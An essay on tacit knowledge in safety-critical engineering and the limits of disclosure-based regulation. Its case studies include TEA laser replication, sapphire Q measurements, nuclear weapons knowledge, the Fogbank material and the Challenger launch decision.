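# Tacit knowledge in safety-critical engineering and the limits of regulation by disclosure

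## What tacit knowledge is and what disclosure rules ask for

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. A machinist uses it to hear that a cut is going wrong, and an engineer uses it when distrusting a test result before finding the fault in it. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people have set down in words, numbers or drawings, so others can copy it without meeting the person who has it.

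The difference matters to those who oversee dangerous technologies because they often rely on documents written by the developer, the organisation that designs or builds the system. This is how regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and, more recently, AI systems do much of their work. A regulator who has only the documents will miss anything they omit. Tacit knowledge is one explanation for such gaps, though people can be too quick to assume it is the cause. A document may also be incomplete because a company kept a secret or because nobody had understood the danger.

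### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Thornton, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). For example, most people can pick out a familiar face from a very large crowd but cannot explain how.

Skills were Polanyi's other main example. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have an entirely wrong idea of how she keeps her balance and still be able to cycle. His explanation was that people know some things by attending to them and others only by relying on them while attending to something else. A batsman, for example, attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke.

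Polanyi argued that teaching a skill does not show that the teacher can put all of it into words, because instructions always leave a gap that the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort of her own. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell her. Medical students, for example, read lists of symptoms in textbooks but cannot use them until they have learnt to apply them at the bedside.

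Polanyi had political reasons for his interest in tacit knowledge. According to Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he feared state planning of science and argued that only people who had practised research could understand and manage it. On that view, it is nearly impossible for a government regulator to do its job well. One can accept Polanyi's observations about skill without accepting this conclusion, but the concept began partly as an argument against outside control, and an industry that wants to avoid regulation can still use it that way.

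The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi gave more workable definitions for engineering in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store, copy and transfer it impersonally, for example in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so it is hard to transfer without the people who hold it.

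The bracket in that definition covers both knowledge that nobody has written down yet and knowledge that nobody could write down. The version of the article reworked for MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* softens the wording, defining tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated *completely* explicitly. This is closer to how engineering works, because most of what a design team knows is partly on paper. The practical question is how much the rest matters.

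### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how physicists learned to build a new type of laser, sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from writing it down.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but goes unstated, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. In Carrigan's account of Iran's uranium centrifuges, for example, the engineers had plenty of information on how to build the machines, yet a significant number became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving minute traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions per minute. A one-sentence instruction to wear fabric gloves would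 have prevented these failures.

Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies work. Soldering is an example from engineering. Dennis notes that many American physicists of the 1930s had taught themselves to solder as radio amateurs, before graduate school refined their skills. A manual can describe a sound joint, but people learn to make one through practice. Collins nevertheless holds that such knowledge can in principle be described. Polanyi himself gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to the square of the speed v divided by that angle (r ∝ v²/α). No human could ride by working this out, though a robot with faster reactions might.

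Industry sometimes moves a bodily skill into a machine. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a standard machine and train people to use it.

Thornton objects to how Collins draws conclusions from such cases. The formula describes the task of cycling, and a robot that follows it does not change what the human rider knows. This distinction matters in practice because a regulator cannot learn from a full and accurate description of a welding process whether the welders at a particular yard are any good at it.

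Collective tacit knowledge rests on a group's shared judgements, which change with the circumstances. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, uses the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. An engineering equivalent would be an instruction to replace any part that shows "excessive wear". Mechanics learn from other mechanics what counts as excessive for a given part in a given type of service.

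Relational and somatic knowledge could in principle be written down, and relational knowledge quite easily, "at least a bit at a time". Collective knowledge could not, "as far as we can foresee". Collins includes that qualification deliberately, since he allows that somebody may one day explain how social understanding works. Others doubt that collective knowledge exists at all. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that claims about collective knowledge confuse what logic requires with what is true of actual groups, and that a social account of understanding can do without them. This dispute matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because an outsider has to spend time among the mechanics to learn either a shared standard or a set of similar habits.

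The kinds are also hard to separate in practice because, as Collins stresses, they usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. An engineer struggling with an incomplete manual cannot tell at first whether she needs one more sentence of instruction or several years of experience.

### Why a procedure cannot cover its own use

Replacing "excessive wear" with a figure in millimetres would solve part of the problem with the mechanics' instruction, and much good engineering consists of such replacements. But someone must still decide where on the part to measure, and whether the figure holds for a part that has always been used in salt air.

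Collins drew the general point from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." Thornton reproduces his illustration. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way writes 10, 12, 14, 16. But "in the same way" allows other continuations, and so does the more exact rule "add a 2", which someone could follow by writing 82, 822, 8222. Each further clarification adds new words that people can also misread.

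The same is true of working procedures. An instruction to tighten a bolt to a stated torque works only if the wrench is accurate and the threads are clean. The writer can add "with clean, dry threads", but the reader must then judge how clean is clean enough. Henry, a physician, gives a medical example in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a review of Collins's book. A flow chart for diagnosing a rash is useful only to a doctor who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn, and so choose the right chart. Control room operators likewise have to recognise which emergency they are in before they can open the emergency procedures at the correct page.

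Written rules can still work. Thornton thinks Collins has misread Wittgenstein, whose point was that people don't actually doubt what a rule means just because they could. A stop sign could in theory mean many things, but regular drivers have no doubt what it means. Procedures work well among people with the same training who are doing familiar work. Problems are more likely when the design is new or the reader comes from outside the group, and a regulator often has to deal with both.

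### What disclosure-based regulation depends on

Disclosure-based regulation requires a developer to publish or file documents about its safety practices, and relies mainly on those documents for oversight. Most regulators combine it with other methods, such as inspecting sites, running their own tests or licensing individual operators. Disclosure is attractive because it leaves design choices to the people who understand the design, costs the state relatively little, and creates a record that courts and journalists can use later.

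*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that better documentation of risk management can make AI development both safer and cheaper, and that openness makes meaningful oversight possible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours transparency, but cautions that it does not by itself guarantee accountability or redress. Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change. The report responds that public disclosure gives governments, the media, civil society and researchers information they can act on together.

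That debate is mostly about what happens after disclosure. There is an earlier problem, which is whether the documents contain what matters in the first place. For a filing to inform a regulator about a hazard, four things have to happen:

- the developer knows about the hazard
- someone at the developer writes it down
- someone at the regulator reads it
- that reader can judge what it means.

A failure at any one of these is enough to defeat the filing, however well the others go.

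Even the developer can lose tacit knowledge when the people who hold it leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that promotes nuclear safety, has worried about this for decades. Its *Guide to Knowledge Management Strategies and Approaches in Nuclear Energy Organizations* (2022) reports that many nuclear organisations noticed the loss in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when their first generation of specialists retired or moved on. An earlier IAEA publication describes typical retirees as people who could answer questions very easily and whose tacit knowledge nobody had ever drawn out. After they leave, fewer people can explain the plant's documents, even though the documents are unchanged.

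How well regulators read a filing depends partly on staff and time, and they can miss a faithfully recorded hazard if the filing is very long. A lack of the knowledge needed to judge it is harder to fix. The IAEA's *Managing Nuclear Safety Knowledge* (2021) treats an adequate base of safety knowledge as essential for regulators as well as operators, and adds that the basis for a regulatory decision may have to remain available beyond the lifetime of the facility. The reader of a document may therefore never have met its author and may have had quite different training. The regulator then faces the same gap as Polanyi's pupil. An inspector who has never seen a corroded pipe will get less from a corrosion report than one who has seen fifty.

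### Five reasons a document falls short

Suppose a valve in a reactor's cooling system tends to stick, but a regulator finds no mention of the problem in the operator's file. There are five possible reasons.

1. Nobody can put the matter into words. An experienced technician senses from the feel of the handwheel that the valve is about to stick, but cannot describe the feeling.
2. Somebody could put it into words, but the people who know it take it for granted. Every technician gives the wheel an extra quarter turn, and it has occurred to none of them that this is worth recording.
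3. Nobody knows it. The valve has never stuck so far, and no one suspects that it will.
4. The developer withholds it. Managers know about the valve and keep it out of the file.
5. What the developer has written is false. The log records a successful test that never took place.

Only the technician's feel for the wheel and the unrecorded quarter turn involve tacit knowledge. An IAEA training presentation draws a similar line between them, using "implicit" for knowledge that organisations have not yet captured and "tacit" only for knowledge that people find difficult to recall. "Nobody can" has to mean that nobody can at present. Engineers might one day build a sensor that registers what the technician feels, as Collins would expect of somatic knowledge, but that does not help a regulator reading the file today.

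Collins would classify the managers' secret as relational tacit knowledge, because outsiders cannot distinguish a secret from anything else that people leave unsaid. For regulation, it is better to separate secrets from other tacit knowledge. Managers who hide a fault know what is missing from the file, so a law with penalties can make them disclose it, but it cannot make technicians disclose a quarter turn they have not noticed they make. Much of what outsiders do not know about AI development may be deliberately withheld. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that public knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models is limited, and accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify this.

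The border between tacit and explicit knowledge is not always clear. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that this ambiguity becomes a strategic resource, for instance when professions defend their autonomy. A developer who tells a regulator that a decision was "a matter of engineering judgement" may be right, but a developer who would prefer not to explain the decision can say the same thing.

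Plain ignorance is easily mistaken for tacit knowledge. In the early days of the lasers Collins studied, some builders copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered. Collins has offered this as an example of people not knowing what they know. Thornton replies that nobody knew anything about the lead, since the builders were not responding to its length and had merely reproduced it. Similarly, nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi of computer programs that correctly predicted the force of an explosion although "you didn't know why it gave you the right answer". Such success looks like hidden expertise, but it may last only until somebody changes a detail.

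Thornton's objection suggests a rough test, which is whether the person would have noticed and corrected the thing if it had been different. The technician with a feel for the valve would react to an odd resistance in the wheel, whereas a laser builder copying a design would have fitted a long lead just as readily if the original had one. The test is hardest to apply after an accident, when everybody knows the cause and can easily remember earlier unease as knowledge. What engineers did, said or wrote beforehand is much better evidence than what they recall for an inquiry.

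## Lasers and nuclear weapons: what written instructions left out

The best evidence of how much written instructions omit comes from people who tried to follow them. A laboratory that copies a device from an article can tell whether the article was enough by whether the copy works. Sociologists have studied attempts to reproduce a laser, a measurement on sapphire crystals and nuclear weapons. The people making these attempts nearly always needed more than the documents contained, but tacit knowledge was only part of the reason.

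### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed laboratories that wanted to build a new kind of gas laser, the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it classified until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment was fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Nobody could dispute whether a copy worked. Collins recalled in a Physics Today interview, *Q&A* (2021), that the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

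In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He located them by asking each one for the names of others, and three checks, including a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, found no more. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Most of the people at these laboratories were still working on the problem or had only just solved it, so they had had little time to forget what had gone wrong.

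Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, and several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Collins counted twelve main transfers of information, and in four of them somebody had moved for a long period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. Builders often went home after a visit, failed, and then called or visited again.

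The teacher's own experience with the laser also mattered. Two people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that passed on the technique had a working laser of its own.

Builders had not thought to mention, for example, how long one wire should be. In the circuit diagram, a line joins a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. People who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A long wire has high inductance, meaning that it resists rapid changes in current, so the laser would not fire. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams show which parts are connected, not how far apart they are.

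Written information could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory had cut the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that the laboratory that struggled could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

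Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists often answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, knowing that the visitors would not think to ask about the important details. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

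Other gaps existed because nobody understood the laser very well. One of the physicists who developed it had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not make it work and gave up. Even the experts' bigger lasers might run only one day in five.

Collins's laser study is harder to interpret than its fame suggests. In 2021 he said that the journals had contained very good information on how to build the laser, but his paper from the time describes the early articles as little more than claims to have got there first. If the paper is right, people who relied on articles failed partly because of secrecy. Visitors can see both what their hosts have kept to themselves and what their hosts have never noticed, so the success of visits does not show which problem was larger.

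Written instructions can also improve. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, and began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

### Sapphire in Moscow and Glasgow

About 25 years later, Collins (2001) found a case in which secrecy mattered less. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, he studied Western attempts to repeat a Russian measurement. The Q, or quality factor, of a material indicates how slowly a vibration in it dies away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because these would add less noise to the signal.

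For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire could reach a Q of 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to confirm this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration fade. Energy can escape through the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, which makes the reading too low, while very few mistakes make it too high. Western physicists who got low readings therefore could not tell whether their technique was poor, the Russian crystals were special or the claim was false. Some Western universities let the Moscow team know that they did not trust the claim.

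In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high reading in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of hanging it, but never got a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said.

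The Glasgow physicists still believed the Russian result when a sceptic might have given up. In June 1999, when Checkhov returned for another week, they measured a Q above 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford on American-grown sapphire with no Russian present. An Australian group also briefly reported confirming the result independently.

The visits gave the Glasgow group, among other things, a sense of how hard the work was. The group used to accept a reading if several runs in a morning agreed, but Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed one. He also saved time where precision did not matter yet. The group had pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved this and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement.

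Other lessons concerned the thread. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and he kept the thread as short as possible. It also needed a little grease. The Glasgow group learned to apply lard, or to draw the thread across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. Some people's skin was more suitable than others', so the group began noting in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread. Too much or too little grease lowered the reading, and experimenters learned to judge the right amount from the band it left on the crystal.

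Some of this was already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues wrote in a book that a fatty film is important where the thread touches the crystal, and suggested pork fat. The book also has a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take it as schematic. The Russians had disclosed these details, but their readers still did not know how much weight to give them. Collins calls this problem mismatched salience, because the expert and the learner attend to different details.

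### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

If copying a small laser takes personal contact, copying a nuclear weapon should take much more. MacKenzie and Spinardi used this idea in 1995 to argue that if design work stopped and no new designers learned from the old ones, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. A country that wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them. This argument challenged the common view that nuclear disarmament cannot last because nobody can uninvent the bomb.

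MacKenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. By then the designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the pair's newspaper article about the research, puts the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling. Dennis adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer.

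These recollections are useful, but the designers had something to gain from them. The United States had stopped designing and testing new weapons, and a laboratory can argue more strongly for keeping its staff if only they have its skills. The history of national weapons programmes provides an independent check on the designers' accounts.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave them top priority, and they set out only to copy the design. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain had sent several scientists to Los Alamos during the war, but its attempt to copy the same bomb took even longer and ended in a different design.

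Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. Even with perfect instructions, the Soviet Union would have needed years to build an entire nuclear industry in a country that the war had devastated. Livermore, founded in 1952, seems a closer comparison, because its staff worked in the same country as Los Alamos and had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. According to Dennis, Livermore's first two nuclear tests failed embarrassingly, but its designers were trying to make weapons quite unlike those of Los Alamos and might have failed at first even with experienced colleagues beside them.

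Evidence about where people trained is more direct. In the 1930s many laboratories wanted a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and its inventor's group at Berkeley had published many papers about it. Dennis reports that only people who had already built a cyclotron succeeded in building one elsewhere, so a physicist in Washington hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Nuclear weapons programmes followed a similar pattern. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreign experts for significant work, but nearly all sent some of their own scientists to train abroad in the programme's early years. South Africa, for example, sent people to laboratories in the United States and Germany, mostly to work on peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

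MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that textbook physics would survive disarmament, and they did not rule out that a group willing to take short cuts could make a crude weapon fairly quickly. Dennis reaches a similar view and calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. Later programmes succeeded, though they had to work out for themselves much of what the Americans had learned. They also had a large advantage over the Americans because they knew from the start that it could be done.

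### Fogbank

In the 2000s the United States had trouble remaking a material it had produced in the 1980s. The material, code-named Fogbank, is classified and is part of the W76 warhead, which submarines carry. The government stopped making Fogbank in the 1990s and dismantled the production plant, keeping only a small pilot plant. It needed more after deciding to extend the warhead's life.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew about production had retired or left.

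When the programme began in 2000, the NNSA listed Fogbank among its highest risks and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over which safety rules applied, and the agency moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes. It also dropped the substitute in 2000, confident that it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against this assumption.

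In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank and launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue". This did not succeed in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not finished until September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million for renewed work on a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

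The NNSA, however, denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had closed a factory and had to start again from nothing, which is always difficult with a complex material, and that the retirement of experienced staff had "further complicated" the task. It also said that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

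GAO and the NNSA both say that experienced people had left and that this made the work harder. They disagree about whether having the remaining documents meant that the NNSA still knew how to make the material. GAO's evidence is stronger, because the NNSA had itself planned time to relearn the process and its answers do not address the complaint about missing records.

Observers drew opposite political lessons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, from May 2009, treated the delays as support for long-standing fears that expertise was eroding as Cold War scientists retired. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, said that people had used the problem to argue for designing new warheads, and replied that the government only had to put some effort into restarting production.

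### Lost knowledge, or knowledge nobody had

Fogbank may be a poor example of tacit knowledge lost when the people who held it retired, although it has become a standard one. If somebody could have written down a process step in 1985 but did not, its loss was due to poor record-keeping rather than to the step being tacit. Better management might also have limited the problem: if the programme had opened its plant on time and kept its pilot plant running, it might have relearned the process without anyone outside noticing.

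The original makers may never have had the missing knowledge. Los Alamos published its account of the recovery, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's short summary of the account, the problem was an impurity. If the workers of the 1980s did not know that an impurity mattered, they made good material partly by luck, and better records or interviews when they retired would not have helped. They would have been in the same position as the laser builders who copied a short lead without knowing why it was short.

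Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos objects more generally to treating tacit knowledge as a stock that drains away. Fogbank gives his objection some support. Roughly a year after discovering the bad batches, the NNSA was making good material with a largely new workforce. Staff had learned by running the pilot plant that certain techniques strongly affected quality, and the agency had brought in help from other laboratories and industry. People can recreate such knowledge by doing the work, and may lose it if they stop, even before they retire.

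This is consistent with the modest version of the uninvention argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that renewed work would be like reinvention, and for Fogbank it was, with the expected cost and delay. The word "uninvented" suggests a more permanent loss than the evidence supports. But Fogbank is an easy case, since the United States still had its laboratories, a pilot plant and a generous budget. It cannot show how long recovery would take for a country that had given up all of these decades earlier.

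### Judging work without repeating it

All these people were trying to do the work themselves. A regulator only has to decide whether somebody else has done it well enough, which can take much less skill. When Collins started, for example, he could not have built a TEA laser, but he could tell that one worked if its beam made a wall smoke.

The Glasgow physicists are a more useful example because they correctly accepted the Russian measurements almost a year before they could repeat them, without having seen a single high reading. The group's leader told Collins that when Checkhov said a certain change would make things worse, they tried it and things got worse. They had also watched how carefully he worked. Both were evidence about Checkhov himself that they could not have got from his publications.

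It was not proof, though, because as Collins notes, cheating would have been very easy, for instance by giving a false time-scale for the decay. Physicists who spend 90 hours in a laboratory with a fraud may also come to trust him. Later measurements settled the question in this case, but regulators often have nothing equivalent. Collins had the same difficulty when he turned from lasers to early gravitational-wave detectors. He could not tell which ones worked, because physicists were still arguing about whether a working detector should be detecting anything. Judging safety is often more like judging those detectors than judging a laser, which could be seen to make a wall smoke. A dangerous design may run for years without an accident.

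The laboratories that relied on articles thought the articles were complete until their lasers failed to fire. A regulator who reads a file and never tries to use it is worse off in this respect, because no such failure will show what the file leaves out.

A reviewer with access to the work also needs the expertise to interpret it. The same GAO report also describes the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, for which the Air Force had appointed an officer to review the NNSA's design and testing. Air Force officials said that he lacked the technical and managerial expertise for this and did not alert them to significant concerns about the tests. The Air Force raised the NNSA's failure to complete all the agreed tests only when most of the testing was over and full production was about to start. The NNSA then agreed to run more tests, scheduled to finish after the refurbished bombs were back in the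 stockpile.

Collins proposes that scientists report how hard a result was to get, which he calls a second-order measure of skill. His imaginary example is a team that needed 17 months and about 165 runs to succeed the first time, and now needs around seven runs for each new sample. A regulator could learn a lot from such figures without understanding the technique, since a test that passed on the first attempt and one that passed on the fortieth may look identical in a file. Collins admits that under current conventions scientists would see reporting this difficulty as a sign of weakness. A developer seeking approval has even more reason to leave out failed attempts, so a regulator would have to ask about them and check the answer against the laboratory notebooks.

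## The Challenger launch decision: engineers' judgement that did not count as data

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch in such cold weather. NASA's managers could therefore question the experts directly, unlike the laboratories that tried to build a laser from an article. Although NASA was the company's customer, its managers, like a regulator, had to decide whether to rely on what a developer told them about a machine they had not built.

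The main record of the conference is the testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Several witnesses had their own conduct to defend, but their accounts agree on the main events.

### What the seals did and why cold mattered

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At every joint, two rubber-like rings called O-rings sealed in the burning fuel's gases, which reached about 1,000 pounds per square inch. The primary ring met the gas first, and the secondary ring was a backup.

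The primary ring had to move to seal the joint. At ignition, gas pushed it across its groove and into the gap between the metal parts. The pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap, so the ring had to spring back fast enough to keep filling it. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's leading experts on the seals, estimated that the secondary ring would probably work as a backup for the first 170 milliseconds. He thought it would be less likely to work after that, and that after 330 milliseconds there might be no backup at all.

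Cold made the rings harder and the grease around them thicker, which slowed sealing. Boisjoly compared sealing with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring took too long to seal, gas could get past it when the secondary ring could no longer stop the leak.

In early 1985 Boisjoly's colleague Arnie Thompson squeezed a short piece of O-ring between two plates and moved the plates apart. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In a real booster, however, gas pressure might help push the ring into place. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) reports that the seals held in four ground firings with the rings at 47 to 50°F. The engineers had good reason to worry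 about cold, but they did not know at what temperature a seal would fail.

### Black soot and grey soot

NASA recovered the boosters after each flight, and engineers took them apart. Boisjoly inspected the pair from a January 1985 launch that had followed several freezing nights. In two joints, hot gas had got past the primary ring (blow-by). The grease between the rings was black "just like coal", over an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in the other. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight.

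Gas also got past a primary O-ring in October 1985, when the rings were at 75°F. Boisjoly had not seen that booster, so he questioned a younger engineer who had. The engineer described light to dark grey splotches over an arc of about 40 degrees. After they compared their photographs, Boisjoly concluded that far more gas had escaped on the cold flight, and that temperature therefore mattered.

This conclusion depended on the colour and amount of the soot. Anyone who noted only whether blow-by had occurred would find it on both a cold day and a warm day and see no pattern.

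### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight and would be about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. They had a few hours to prepare. The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that they divided up the charts and never looked over the whole set together. Most of the charts were handwritten, and the engineers were still faxing them when the conference was due to start.

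The teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Florida time and linked 34 people at Thiokol in Utah, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. The charts covered earlier damage to the boosters' O-rings, the ground firings and various laboratory tests. Some of this evidence weakened the case that cold impaired the rings. In small-scale tests with cold gas, for example, they had performed as well at 30°F as at ordinary temperatures. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, ended by recommending against a launch with the rings below 53°F.

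George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Someone pointed out that there had also been blow-by on the warm flight in October.

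Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had been much worse. When asked to put his concern in numbers, he said he could not. He knew only that colder was "away from goodness". He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the rings responded, but the test machine kept breaking down and other work took priority.

Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly showed them the photographs again. Both gave up when no one would listen. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation.

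The managers reasoned that a ring would still seal even if gas eroded it three times as deeply as in the previous worst case. If the primary ring did fail, the secondary ring would be in position. But as Boisjoly told the Commission, "Erosion was not the issue." He feared that the ring would not seal in time. The erosion figure did not measure that risk, and the 27 tests behind it had not involved any blow-by.

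When the conference resumed, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked for further comments, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning, at a temperature of 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

### Why observation carried little weight

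The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. After years in the archives, Vaughan came to see the decision as a mistake by people following their organisation's rules.

In Vaughan's account, NASA engineers used hunches and observation freely in the laboratory, but a launch recommendation required a flawless argument from quantitative data. Thiokol's argument did not meet this standard. The 53°F limit came from what Boisjoly had seen on one flight, and the charts also included good results at 30°F and a leak at 75°F. Vaughan reports that all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers.

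The past advice of the engineers who opposed the launch also counted against them. They had repeatedly recommended flying after finding damaged rings, each time with an analysis of why the damage was acceptable. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalization of deviance. Some of the engineers' charts came from those earlier presentations, so NASA's managers had already seen the same data used to support a launch.

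Vaughan thinks that NASA should have required numbers for a decision to launch but treated an engineer's concern as enough reason to wait. Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready, but that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. Five of Challenger's six joints held in the cold, so a proof that cold seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

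This explains why the people who asked for numbers thought the request reasonable, but not why they accepted such thin evidence in favour of launching. Mulloy relied partly on two tests at 30°F, neither in an actual joint. NASA had also given weight to observation when it favoured flying. Boisjoly testified that he doubted Thiokol could have persuaded NASA to continue flying after the January 1985 flight if he had not seen the joints himself. NASA's managers seem to have applied their standard more strictly to advice that would stop a launch, probably because of the schedule. Vaughan herself notes that a 53°F limit would have become a rule for all later launches, a serious complication for a programme with a tight schedule.

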